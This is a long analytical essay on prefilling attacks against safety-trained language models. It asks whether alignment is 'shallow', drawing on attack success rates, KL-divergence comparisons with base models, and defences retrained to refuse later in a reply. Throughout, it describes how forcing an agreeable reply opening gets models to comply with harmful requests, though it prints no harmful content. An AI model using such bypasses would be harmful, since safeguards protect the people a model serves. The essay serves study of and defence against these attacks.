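3. So the model can still produce the harmful content, and its safety on that path depends on how the reply begins.
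4. After the opening, the aligned model behaves as its base model would.
5. So safety training changed the probabilities in the opening and left the later ones alone.
6. So the number of tokens that training changed is the right measure of its depth.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and together they support step 3. A prefilling attack on an aligned model gives no evidence for step 4, which steps 5 and 6 depend on.

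### What follows from the observations

Both observations hold better for some models than for others. Without a prefilled opening, Llama-2 almost never complied with a harmful request, but some later models often did. When Struppek and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B each of 179 harmful requests five times with no prefilled opening, it gave a seriously helpful answer to as many as 67% of them. Prefilling raised that to 93%, a much smaller increase than in a model that starts near zero.

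The success rate after a forced opening also varies with the model and with how replies are judged. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) forced the first six tokens of replies from nine open models and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase. The rate ranged from 20% on Llama-2 13B to 93% on Falcon-7B, so most of Llama-2 13B's replies still contained a refusal phrase. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 73% by this count but 23% according to a model fine-tuned to judge replies.

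If both observations hold, step 3 follows, because a model's next-token probabilities after an opening do not depend on who wrote it. If a model writes an agreeable opening on its own in one reply out of a hundred, forcing that opening produces the continuations that would have followed in those replies. Sampling enough ordinary replies would eventually produce them too.

The two rates also limit how often the model can write the opening itself. For a single request $x$, let $H$ stand for a harmful reply and $o$ for the opening. Harmful replies that begin with $o$ are only some of all harmful replies, so

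$$P(H \mid x) \ge P(o \mid x) \, P(H \mid x, o)$$

Suppose a model complies with harmful requests 1% of the time without a prefill and 60% of the time when its reply is prefilled with a particular opening. It can then write that opening itself in at most one reply in 60, since 60% of those replies would comply. The model therefore avoids harmful answers that begin this way mainly by rarely writing the opening. These rates don't show how it avoids harmful answers that begin in other ways, which training might block at a later point.

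The attack can also understate what a model can produce. Struppek and colleagues compared successful replies after forced openings with replies from versions of the same models with weights edited to remove refusals. A judge model preferred the edited version's reply in 86% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, based on clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS-120B, however, it preferred the reply after the forced opening 87% of the time. An answer that lacks detail may therefore reflect the opening, some remaining effect of safety training, or a lack of knowledge.

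### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows why step 4 needs separate evidence. Two aligned models, A and B, each comply with 1% of harmful requests without a prefilled opening and with 60% when given the same opening. Their base models both comply with 70% of requests without the opening and differ only with it.

| | No opening | After the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model A | 1% | 60% |
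| Base model A | 70% | 60% |
| Aligned model B | 1% | 60% |
| Base model B | 70% | 95% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each point as a choice between two outcomes, complying and not complying. If the aligned model complies with probability $p$ and the base model with probability $q$, the KL divergence between them is

$$D = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With no opening, $p$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.70 for both pairs, so the divergence is about 1.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After the opening, the two models in pair A comply equally often, so the divergence is 0. In pair B, $p$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.95, so the divergence is about 0.56 nats.

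Safety training cut the rate at which model B complied after the opening by 35 percentage points, but made no such difference in model A. Someone who ran the prefilling attack on only the two aligned models would find a 60% compliance rate in both and could not tell them apart.

The zero for pair A also does not mean that training left the model's replies unchanged. Sorting all possible replies into two kinds can hide differences between models but not create them, so the two-way figure is a lower bound on the divergence over the whole continuation. Training could have changed the tone of the replies, added warnings, or made the model safer on some requests and less safe on others.

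Real results often lack the base model's rate of harmful replies after the same prefill. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies to their 330 requests without a prefill, but gave them 42% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% of the time after 40. Its base model gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests without a prefill. Whether Llama-2-7B-Chat is more like A or B depends on how often the base model would give harmful replies after the same 40 tokens. If its rate stayed near 69%, training made only a modest difference at that point, but if it rose to 95%, the difference was large.

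### Recognising harm, and counting tokens

The attacked models are transformers that read from left to right, so what a model computes at each token depends only on that token and those before it. Because the opening comes after the request, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out, whatever the model computed while reading the request is exactly the same with and without the attack. Some people concluded from the attack that a model which complies has failed to recognise the request as harmful. The opening is unlikely to cause such a failure because it cannot erase what the model has already computed, though the model may fail to act on that information later.

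Some outputs suggest the same. In several of the reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues tested, successful attacks typically produced harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the answer.

A model can also lose most of its ability to produce harmful content while still recognising it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parameters that supported harmful replies but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set these parameters, at most about 0.001% of the total, to zero. The altered models mostly stopped giving harmful answers, even when the opening of the reply was prefilled, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Whether a model complies is therefore weak evidence about what it has recognised.

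Step 6 has a different problem, because openings of similar length can commit a model to very different things. Across six large models, Struppek and colleagues found that a prefill making a general offer of help succeeded on 20% of requests on average, while one that also named the task succeeded on 47%. Both filled the positions where a refusal would normally begin. If success depended only on getting past a certain number of tokens, naming the task should have made much less difference.

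A token count also depends on where a model states its decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request in writing before deciding how to respond. The divergence between this model and an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that gave the decision, and then faded. That training reaches deep when counted from the start of the reply, but its effect is still concentrated around a single decision, much as the effect of ordinary safety training is concentrated around the start of a refusal.

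### Four explanations for one result

At least four explanations fit a low rate of harmful replies with no opening and a high rate after one:

- Safety training left the later probabilities unchanged. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, it changed only the first token's. This explanation predicts that aligned and base models will behave alike after any opening that gets past the changed tokens.
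- Models continue text coherently, and a harmful answer is a natural way to continue an agreeable opening. This predicts that the opening will make harmful replies more common in base models too, and that its content will matter more than its length. Openings should also steer replies to harmless requests. Training may still have made refusal more likely after the opening, but not by enough.
- The training data never included replies that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This predicts that adding such examples will bring refusals back.
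- The model settles whether to refuse once, before the reply begins, and does not return to the question. This predicts that even an irrelevant opening will prevent a refusal, and that signs of the decision will be present inside the model before the first token of the reply.

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, gaps in the training data could be why later probabilities stayed the same, and the pull towards coherent text would then determine what the model wrote.

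The case for coherent continuation needs no assumption about safety training at all. *One Word at a Time* (2026) proves from Bayes' rule that an opening raises the chance of a harmful reply whenever it fits harmful replies better, on average, than other replies. Written as odds, with $\bar H$ for a reply that is not harmful, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid x, o)}{P(\bar H \mid x, o)} = \frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(\bar H \mid x)} \times \frac{P(o \mid x, H)}{P(o \mid x, \bar H)}$$

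The last fraction is the rate at which harmful replies begin with the opening, divided by the rate at which other replies do. In the example above, both aligned models go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 2, so the fraction is about 150. It is large because refusals almost never begin by agreeing. For base model B, which had no refusal training, the same calculation gives about 8.

We would therefore expect the rise in step 2 from any competent text predictor. It also happens in real base models. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, the rate for the base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 32% with no opening to 87% with one.

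Qi and colleagues had two reasons to think that training data would miss these cases. People who write example replies are unlikely to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on replies the model generates, so once the model has learned to start with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. Both reasons are plausible, but a model's behaviour after a forced opening cannot confirm them, because it does not show what the model was trained on. Even if the data has this gap, training could still change the model's probabilities there, since training on some inputs usually changes behaviour on others.

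Llama-2 and Llama 3 both sometimes refused several words into an agreeable reply, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the idea that the model decides whether to refuse only once, at the start. The model may still form a decision early that the opening of the reply then outweighs. *J-Anchor* (2026) proposes a defence that takes as its reference point the token marking the start of the assistant's turn, just before the first position an attacker can fill. That choice would make little sense unless the model had already computed something relevant to refusal by then.

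### Controls that needed only more outputs

Researchers could have narrowed down these explanations in 2023 without looking inside a model. Five controls would have helped:

- The same opening on the base model would separate the effect of safety training from the effect of the opening.
- A neutral opening, which neither agrees nor refuses, would test whether a model needs encouragement to comply or only a missed chance to refuse.
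- A refusal opening on the base model would test whether a few words of refusal are enough to make an untrained model look safe.
- Openings of graded length, with the degree of commitment held constant, would test whether position matters by itself.
- Harmless requests with the same kinds of opening would reveal how far an opening steers or damages a reply when there is nothing to refuse.

The base-model control is the most important because it supplies the number missing from step 4. In 2023, Vega and colleagues used a base model to write their openings but did not report how that model responded when attacked with them. In 2024, Xue and colleagues ran a partial version of the control, comparing Vicuna-13B with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, which they classed as unaligned, at several lengths of opening. They concluded that safety alignment did not help against the attack. But Wizard-Vicuna is a separately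 fine-tuned chat model, not Vicuna's base model, and Vicuna had been easy to attack in earlier tests.

Struppek and colleagues' results allow the comparison for many pairs of models. The table gives the share of requests that got a seriously helpful answer in at least one of five tries. For forced openings, it uses the type that worked best on each model. The aligned Qwen3 models skipped their reasoning stage.

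| Model | Base, no opening | Aligned, no opening | Base, forced opening | Aligned, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.6% | 8.4% | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.5% | 7.3% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.5% | 3.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 53.6% | 3.4% | 89.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 67.0% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 36.3% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53.6% | 23.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

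At first sight, this strongly supports step 4. The base and aligned versions of Qwen3 14B scored 30 percentage points apart without a prefilled opening, but the same with one.

But allowing several tries per request shrinks differences near the top of the scale. Suppose both B models from the example got five independent tries at every request. The aligned model's rate would rise from 60% to 99%, and the base model's from 95% to almost 100%, so the gap would shrink from 35 points to about one. The two scores might also come from different openings, because the type that works best could differ between a base model and its aligned version.

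The Llama figures are also hard to interpret because, with no prefilled opening, the aligned 8B model gave helpful harmful answers more often than its base model, which is the reverse of what safety training should do. The likely reason is that base models are poor at answering requests. In the base model's best round, one judge, which assessed only whether a reply was harmful, flagged at least one reply to 99% of requests. The other judge, which also rated how useful the replies were, did so for only 43%. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to an attacker and training it to refuse makes it less useful, so equal scores after an opening could mean that neither kind of training had any effect there or that the two effects cancelled out.

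Some base models may also have been through at least part of an alignment process. Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained Qwen models already refused some harmful requests, and suggested this was why. Comparing a safety-trained model with such a base model would understate what safety training had changed.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* avoids the problem of repeated tries because it scores one reply per request. It counted replies with harmful step-by-step content after the same short agreeable opening. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate was 64% for the base model and 51% for the aligned one. With about 100 requests, a gap of that size could partly be chance. The two-way formula gives a divergence of only about 0.04 nats, so this pair looks like A.

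The larger Qwen2.5-7B looks more like B. Its base model produced such content 68% of the time and its aligned version only 16%, a divergence of about 0.58 nats. The aligned model refused outright in only about a quarter of cases, so counting refusals would have missed much of the difference. The automated rule used for counting missed some harmful prose that gave no steps, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, a gap of 52 points is hard to reconcile with training having changed only the opening. The paper concludes from a separate test of the models' attention that the opening keeps the model on course mainly through ordinary text prediction. That could be true even if training substantially changed what the 7B model wrote after the opening.

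In the same study, the aligned Qwen2.5-1.5B model refused harmful requests at most 7% of the time when its reply began with a neutral opening that promised a fun fact or a poem. The poem opening never led to harmful step-by-step content, whereas the agreeable opening did so 47% of the time in the same run. Filling the start of the reply was therefore enough to prevent most refusals, even without agreeing to the harmful task, but whether a harmful answer followed depended on what the opening said. An attack success rate for an agreeable opening combines these two effects.

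That result is consistent with safety training leaving later token probabilities unchanged, and also with the model making an early decision that it does not revisit. The lack of harmful content is consistent with the model continuing the text coherently. The result counts against the simple idea that a model refuses unless something persuades it to agree. But the test covered only one small model, and larger ones may return to the request sooner.

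Prefilling can also be used in reverse, to start a reply with a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that forcing a base model to begin with a few words of refusal made most of its replies safe. This established that changing the opening could be enough to make replies safe, but not that safety training had changed only the opening.

Tests with progressively longer prefills are harder to interpret when the longer prefills also commit the model further to a harmful answer, as they did in Haize Labs' tests. Qi and colleagues' test on Llama-2 had the same problem. The attack success rate rose by about 9 percentage points between 5 and 10 prefilled tokens, by 5 between 10 and 20, and by only 1 between 20 and 40. This levelling off would be expected if most of safety training's effect came early, but also if the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer had already established what kind of text it was.

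Testing harmless requests also helps avoid crediting safety training when an attack fails because of the opening itself. Struppek and colleagues forced openings on replies to maths problems. Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy with most types of opening, but they did worse after openings that broke up the text, such as words written backwards. Those same openings also had low success rates on harmful requests, and at least some of that apparent resistance was probably confusion. GPT-OSS-120B lost between 10 and 54 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 96%, but the team had also made it skip its reasoning for this test, so the opening alone did not cause the loss.

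### Questions that outputs could not answer

With all five controls, researchers could have tested step 4 fairly well. Step 5 is about probabilities, which sampled outputs measure imprecisely. Suppose that, at some point after the opening, a base model would begin a refusal once in 100,000 replies and the aligned model once in 100. Training would have made refusal a thousand times more likely there, but a team that sampled 100 replies from the aligned model would expect only one refusal and could easily see none. With access to both models' probabilities, the team could measure the difference by running each model once on the same text.

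Later measurements of divergence from the base model confirmed that safety training acts mainly, but not only, on the first output tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that this divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 late in it.

Even a complete set of output probabilities would not be enough to determine whether a model had classified a request as one to refuse before its reply began. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every continuation even if only one had classified the request this way before following the prefilled opening. Telling them apart would require examining their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads.

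Orgad and colleagues' work on parameters is another reason not to infer too much from a successful attack. They removed parameters from aligned and pretrained versions of the same models and measured, under forced openings, how much harmfulness fell relative to the general knowledge lost. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the aligned versions lost less general knowledge for a given drop in harmfulness, and their harmful replies depended on a more separable set of parameters. Alignment training had apparently reorganised how these models produced harmful answers, even though a forced opening could still elicit them. The team acknowledged that the effect of alignment is difficult to separate from that of extra training in general. The change in parameters may not have changed the probabilities after an opening, but it does rule out the idea that training affected only the first few words.

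Testing the explanation based on missing training data required changing the training. Qi and colleagues added examples that turn from a harmful beginning to a refusal, which made forced openings far less effective. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a training method aimed at attacks in the prompt, not at forced openings. The average success rate of forced openings still fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Models can therefore learn to refuse after an agreeable opening without training designed for that case. But the gain was uneven, and Llama 3 8B still gave harmful replies 84% to 88% of the time.

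Retraining a model on examples of refusal after a forced opening can show that the weakness is repairable and that the model is capable of changing course, but not that a lack of such examples caused the weakness. Enough training towards refusal might succeed even if the cause was instead a strong tendency to continue text coherently.

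## Comparing aligned and base models token by token, December 2023 to June 2024

Researchers who have a model's token probabilities can check directly whether safety training left the later ones unchanged. From December 2023, several teams gave the base and aligned versions of a model the same text and compared their predictions at each position. The first team was not studying jailbreaks.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

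Earlier in 2023, the LIMA team had fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and produced a surprisingly good assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that alignment training may do little more than teach a base model which formats to use with people. Their result supported this only indirectly, by showing that a little training was enough. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wanted to see what alignment training had changed.

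In this comparison, an aligned model answers a request, choosing the most probable token each time. For each position in the answer, the base model then receives the request and the reply up to that point, and ranks the possible next tokens. A position is called unshifted if the aligned model's token is the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

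Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The share outside the top three was similarly low, between about 5% and 8%, for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two chat models aligned only through supervised fine-tuning.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as greetings, thanks, "However" and "Remember", or were words used in apologies and refusals. Most words that carried facts were unshifted. In one example, the base model could answer a question fluently once its reply began with a few polite words. Those words served as a prefill, although the question was harmless and the model had no safety training to bypass.

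Lin and colleagues also averaged their measures by token position. The KL divergence between the two models fell over the course of the reply, and the probability the base model gave the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's token ranked on average among the base model's top five.

The study examined alignment in general, using 800 ordinary requests and 200 that tested safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat got a perfect average safety score on those 200, so its replies were presumably refusals or safe redirections. For these requests, the comparison therefore tested whether a base model would continue a refusal much as an aligned model would. It could not show what either model would do after the start of a harmful answer.

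The figures also fit a change confined to the opening less well than the falling curve suggests. Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies averaged 247 words, so the roughly 8% of tokens that shifted comes to at least 19 in a typical reply. At most five of those can be in the first five positions, so roughly three-quarters or more must have come later, even though shifted tokens were densest at the start.

### The same pattern without safety training

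Finetuning can change the opening of a model's output most even when it teaches the model nothing about safety or conversation. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million abstracts of medical papers. To separate what the models learned about topic, style and facts, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web pages with one of the three changed. For instance, one rewrite put an abstract in a casual style but kept its content, and another turned it into rap. The difference between the log-probabilities of the original and the rewrite measured how much more likely a model was to produce one style than the other.

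In Llama 2 13B, the preference for medical topics and academic style grew most in the first ten tokens of a text, and most of that growth came from the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The preference grew much less after the hundredth token. Factual knowledge changed more evenly across the text.

This is probably because a model's predictions at the start of a text depend mostly on which kinds of text its training made likely, and fine-tuning changes those likelihoods. A few words later, base and fine-tuned models can both infer the topic and style from the text itself.

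An experiment in *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) supports this. Ordinary fine-tuning on a specialised subject significantly changed how well a model predicted the first few tokens of general web text. When the training texts came with a context that already revealed their topic, fine-tuning did not have to shift the model's predictions towards that topic, and its predictions for web text hardly changed at any position.

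An assistant's reply follows a request, which usually settles the reply's topic but not its tone or whether it will comply or refuse. At the first token, a base model has little evidence of either, but by the tenth, the text usually makes both clear.

Zhang and Wu found that the preferences in later tokens were weak, but kept growing with more training and lasted to the end of the text. Added up, they significantly changed the probability of the whole document. Much of the total change can therefore lie in later tokens, even when the change per token falls steeply with position.

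### Harmful requests

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on harmful requests in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, first posted in January 2024. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy they had fine-tuned on harmful answers until it complied with over 95% of malicious questions. The KL divergence between the two models, averaged over 500 samples, fell as the reply went on. The models also shared more than half of their ten most probable tokens, and this overlap grew as the preceding text got longer.

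Zhao and colleagues concluded that safe models tend to refuse at first but are likely to continue a harmful answer once the reply contains the start of one. They saw the same pattern when the prompt included adversarial text.

The comparison has an advantage over one with a base model. Both models came from Llama-2-7B-Chat and probably shared much of its manner, so less of the difference between them came from the general change from text predictor to assistant. However, it measured where harmful fine-tuning had changed a safe model, and safety training may have changed the base model in other places too. If harmful fine-tuning undid the opening refusal but left other effects of safety training in place, both models would share those effects, and the divergence between them would not include them.

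The team also compared the harmful 7B model with the 13B version of Llama-2-Chat and found a larger divergence, which they took as a sign that the stronger model resists harmful input better. That inference is weak because models of different sizes diverge for many reasons unrelated to safety. A harmful version of the 13B model would have been a better comparison.

In June 2024, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, each paired with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both models, the KL divergence between the two versions was significantly higher in the first few tokens of the answer than in later ones. Qi and colleagues described this divergence as a budget that training had used mostly on the first few tokens.

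Lin and colleagues gave a base model the start of a refusal, and its predictions agreed with the aligned model's. This was expected, since a refusal is easy to continue. Agreement partway through a harmful answer is more informative, because an aligned model that had learned to stop there would assign some probability to stopping.

### Harmful openings of graded length

For their prefilling tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues took the forced openings from the same harmful answers. The 2025 version of the paper added openings of 80 and 160 tokens.

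| Tokens of harmful answer forced | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 80 | 48% |
| 160 | 48% |

(GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The team left the system prompt empty, which generally makes the attack more successful.)

The first five prefilled tokens raised the attack's success rate by far the most, and the aligned and base models also diverged most at these positions. With longer prefills, the success rate rose slowly and then fell.

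If safety training stopped having an effect after the opening tokens, the rate should level off with longer prefills. Instead, it fell by about nine percentage points at 80 tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, since repeated runs at the shorter lengths varied by only one or two points. With 80 or 160 tokens of the answer already in place, the model has less left to add, and a judge may be less likely to give the remainder the top rating. The longer prefills may also have given the model more chances to detect harmful content and stop. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

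The text and tables of both versions report success rates after harmful openings for aligned models only, so the base-model control is missing.

### Refusal openings on a base model

Qi and colleagues forced the base models to begin their replies with the first words of a refusal and measured how often the rest of the reply was harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
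| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| A bare apology | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| An apology followed by a refusal | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned Gemma gave harmful responses 2.1% of the time when it wrote its own opening, and the Gemma base model did so slightly less often when given the longest opening. The aligned Llama-2 gave no harmful responses, whether or not it was given an opening.

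Qi and colleagues explained that a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, because it has learned the pattern from ordinary text. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal's first few words more likely. They called this a shortcut and took the divergence curve as evidence that it occurs in real models.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much the opening words alone reduce harmful replies. If the base model had taken over after the "I cannot" or "I apologize" that began 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies, 14% to 16% of those replies would have been harmful. Even if all of the other 3.9% were harmful, the total would be at most 20%, so two words would lower the rate from 69% to 20% or less. If every refusal had continued to the longest form in the table before the base model took over, the total would be at most about 6%. The estimate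 supports the claim that the opening accounts for most of the reduction, provided that "opening" means a full clause and not just the first word or two.

Lin and colleagues had found another way to get safe replies from a base model. They wrote a prompt with rules and three example conversations, including one in which the assistant declined a request to hurt someone. On the 200 safety requests, ChatGPT scored the Llama-2-7B base model's replies at 1.57 out of 5 with a plain template and 4.29 with the rules and examples. With eight examples the score rose to 4.97, close to the chat model's 5.00. Example conversations without the rules or the special style scored only 1.97.

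Both experiments showed that a base model needs only a cue to refuse. Safety training could therefore have worked by changing only the model's first output tokens, but neither experiment showed that it had changed nothing else.

### Why the curve might fall anyway

The evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first output tokens is the divergence curve, which shows that aligned and base models differ most at those tokens. Similar curves appeared in comparisons that had little or nothing to do with safety training.

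| Study | Training that separated the two models | Text they read |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | From base model to assistant | The assistant's own replies, mostly to ordinary requests |
| Zhang and Wu | Further training on medical abstracts | Abstracts, web pages and rewrites of both |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Replies to harmful and to general questions |
| Qi and colleagues | From base model to assistant | Harmful answers from another model |

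Zhao and colleagues found that the divergence between their models decreased at later tokens on general questions as well as on malicious ones. A decrease on harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to safety.

Some of the early divergence surely comes from the chat model's style. Qi and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns high probability to a few cheerful stock openings when it answers ordinary requests. When they fine-tuned it on harmless tasks whose answers lacked such openings, the first few tokens produced by far the largest training signal. Safety training must still cause part of the early peak on harmful requests, because the first tokens there are mostly refusals. A good control would measure the curve on harmless requests too, to see how much steeper the curve for harmful requests is.

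Another reason for the curve to fall is that later tokens are much easier to predict than the first. Partway through a sentence or a numbered list, the preceding text often leaves only one sensible next token, and two models will agree on it even if their training differed. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the base model's probabilities came close to 1 late in the reply, which suggests that this happened often. Comparing only positions where the base model was equally uncertain would remove much of this effect.

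Averaging by position also favours the opening. Every reply has its first decision at position 1, so the average at that position combines 330 decisions of the same kind. Later chances to turn back, such as the start of a new sentence or a new step, fall at different positions in different answers. Suppose the two models diverge by 3 nats at each such point, exactly as much as at the first token, and by 0.05 nats everywhere else. If one position in 25 is a turning point, the average late in the reply is

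$$\frac{1}{25} \times 3 + \frac{24}{25} \times 0.05 \approx 0.17$$

The averaged curve would drop about eighteenfold even though training had changed every turning point equally. This could be happening in practice, because many of the shifted words that Lin and colleagues found, such as "However", "Instead" and "Remember", tend to begin sentences. Sorting positions by their role in the text would test this.

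A small divergence can also conceal a large difference in behaviour. If the base model would begin a refusal at some late position once in 100,000 times and the aligned model once in 100, the two-way formula gives

$$D = 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.00001} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.99999} \approx 0.06$$

If an aligned model started a refusal at the first token 96% of the time and a base model did so 1% of the time, they would differ there by about 4.3 nats, about 70 times the 0.06 nats at a later position. The later difference would be barely visible on a graph scaled to the first token. Yet over 100 such later positions, the aligned model would turn to a refusal in 63% of replies and the base model in 0.1%.

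The effect builds up because divergences add along a reply. If an aligned model continues from an opening of $k$ tokens, its total divergence from the base model over the rest of the reply is

$$D_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[D_t\right]$$

where the average is over the continuations that the aligned model itself would write. A low curve over hundreds of tokens can still have a large sum. The later measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence settled at about 0.5 nats late in the reply, illustrate the point: 0.5 nats is several times larger than the 0.06 in the example. Those nats could reflect nothing more than tone, but they leave plenty of room for an effect on safety.

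The sum in the formula also requires the divergence on text that the aligned model itself would write after the opening, including replies in which it begins to hedge or stop complying. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that complied throughout, so the curve leaves out whatever the aligned model would have done differently after its first hesitation.

The borrowed text cannot affect the first position, where the models have only the request as input. From the second position on, it could raise or lower the curve. Fluent assistant-style prose gives the base model an example of how an assistant writes, which should bring the two models' predictions closer together. But neither model would have chosen exactly those words, and their predictions may differ more on unfamiliar text than on text they generated themselves. Repeating the measurement on continuations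 sampled from the aligned model would show how much this matters.

The 2025 version of the paper acknowledges that the divergence doesn't show whether a difference between the models makes one safer. It uses attacks rather than the divergence curve to show that a model retrained to refuse later in a reply was safer.

The measurements support the conclusion that safety-trained models of that period differed from their base models far more at a typical early token position than at a typical late one. They also offer a good explanation of why forced openings worked so well on Llama-2 and Gemma. Qi and colleagues go further than the measurements support when they say that the later probabilities remain "largely unaffected". That may be true of those two models, but an average over positions in text the models did not write could look the same even if it were false.

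### Which came first

Attacks on the opening of a response predate all of these measurements. Users were asking models for agreeable openings by the winter of 2022–23, Wei and colleagues analysed the practice in July 2023, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues forced openings on open models that October. Lin and colleagues published the first comparison of aligned and base models by token position at the start of December, about two weeks before Vega and colleagues published their priming attack. Some of the best-known forced openings came after that comparison.

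The order of publication is weak evidence of influence. Lin and colleagues took their question from LIMA and used their answer to argue that developers might align some models by prompting alone. They took 100 of their test requests from a jailbreak study's dataset, but their argument did not involve attacks. Zhang and Wu were studying why models forget things when they learn a new subject.

Zhao and colleagues drew on both lines of work. They used the falling divergence to motivate a new attack, and the published version of their paper also discusses forced openings, citing Zhang, Guo and colleagues' finding that forcing a single agreeable word succeeded only 33% of the time on a Llama-2 model.

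Qi and colleagues submitted their paper on 10 June 2024. They credit all three earlier teams with noticing similar patterns by token position, and say that shallow alignment helps explain prefilling attacks. They describe the attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues and by Haize Labs, both from April 2024, as "very recent concurrent work". That description is fair for those two projects, but it leaves out the forced openings of 2023.

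The 2025 version corrects some of this. It drops the word "concurrent", adds Vega and colleagues to the list, and acknowledges that well-known jailbreaks, including those of Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, had already exploited forms of the same effect. It presents the general notion that connects these jailbreaks as its own contribution.

Prefilling attacks may have influenced the measurements more than the citations suggest, because published papers often present ideas in a different order from the one in which people had them. But according to the published record, researchers arrived at the divergence curve by asking how little alignment training changes a model, and they could have done so even if nobody had ever prefilled a response.

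## Changing the training to test the explanation, June 2024 to 2026

Comparing two finished models shows where they differ, but not how training produced the difference. Qi and colleagues therefore also changed the training. Their starting point was the most extreme shallow model imaginable. Write $h$ for a harmful answer, $h_1$ for its first token and $h_{>1}$ for the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

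This model gives the harmful answer only if someone else writes the first token. It would look perfectly safe in a test on ordinary requests and under any training method that scores only its own replies.

### Why later tokens might get little training signal

Qi and colleagues blamed gaps in the training data: example replies rarely refuse partway through, and a model that refuses at once rarely generates a harmful start for RLHF to penalise. For RLHF, a short derivation shows how such a gap affects the training signal. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for a reply, and let $s$ stand for the request plus the reply so far. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability that the model's own reply passes through $s$, and $Q(s,v)$ the average reward when the next token is $v$. The standard policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters $\theta$:

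$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Collecting the terms that belong to each partial reply turns this into

$$\sum_s \rho(s) \; \mathrm{Cov}_{v}\big(Q(s,v), \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\big)$$

where the covariance is over the model's own choice of next token. (It appears because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero.)

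A partial reply can therefore contribute almost nothing, either because the model hardly ever produces it, so $\rho(s)$ is close to 0, or because the next token makes no difference to the expected reward, so the covariance is 0.

Qi and colleagues argue that RLHF gives a model very little practice at stopping a harmful answer partway through, because the model rarely starts one during training. For example, if a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 replies, it will do so about ten times in 100,000 training replies.

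The argument is weakest for the beginning of training. A model that still complied with most harmful requests would often start harmful answers, and training would reward it for breaking them off. The argument therefore needs the model to learn to refuse at the first token before it learns much about later ones. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, but Qi and colleagues could not check it without access to Llama-2's alignment data.

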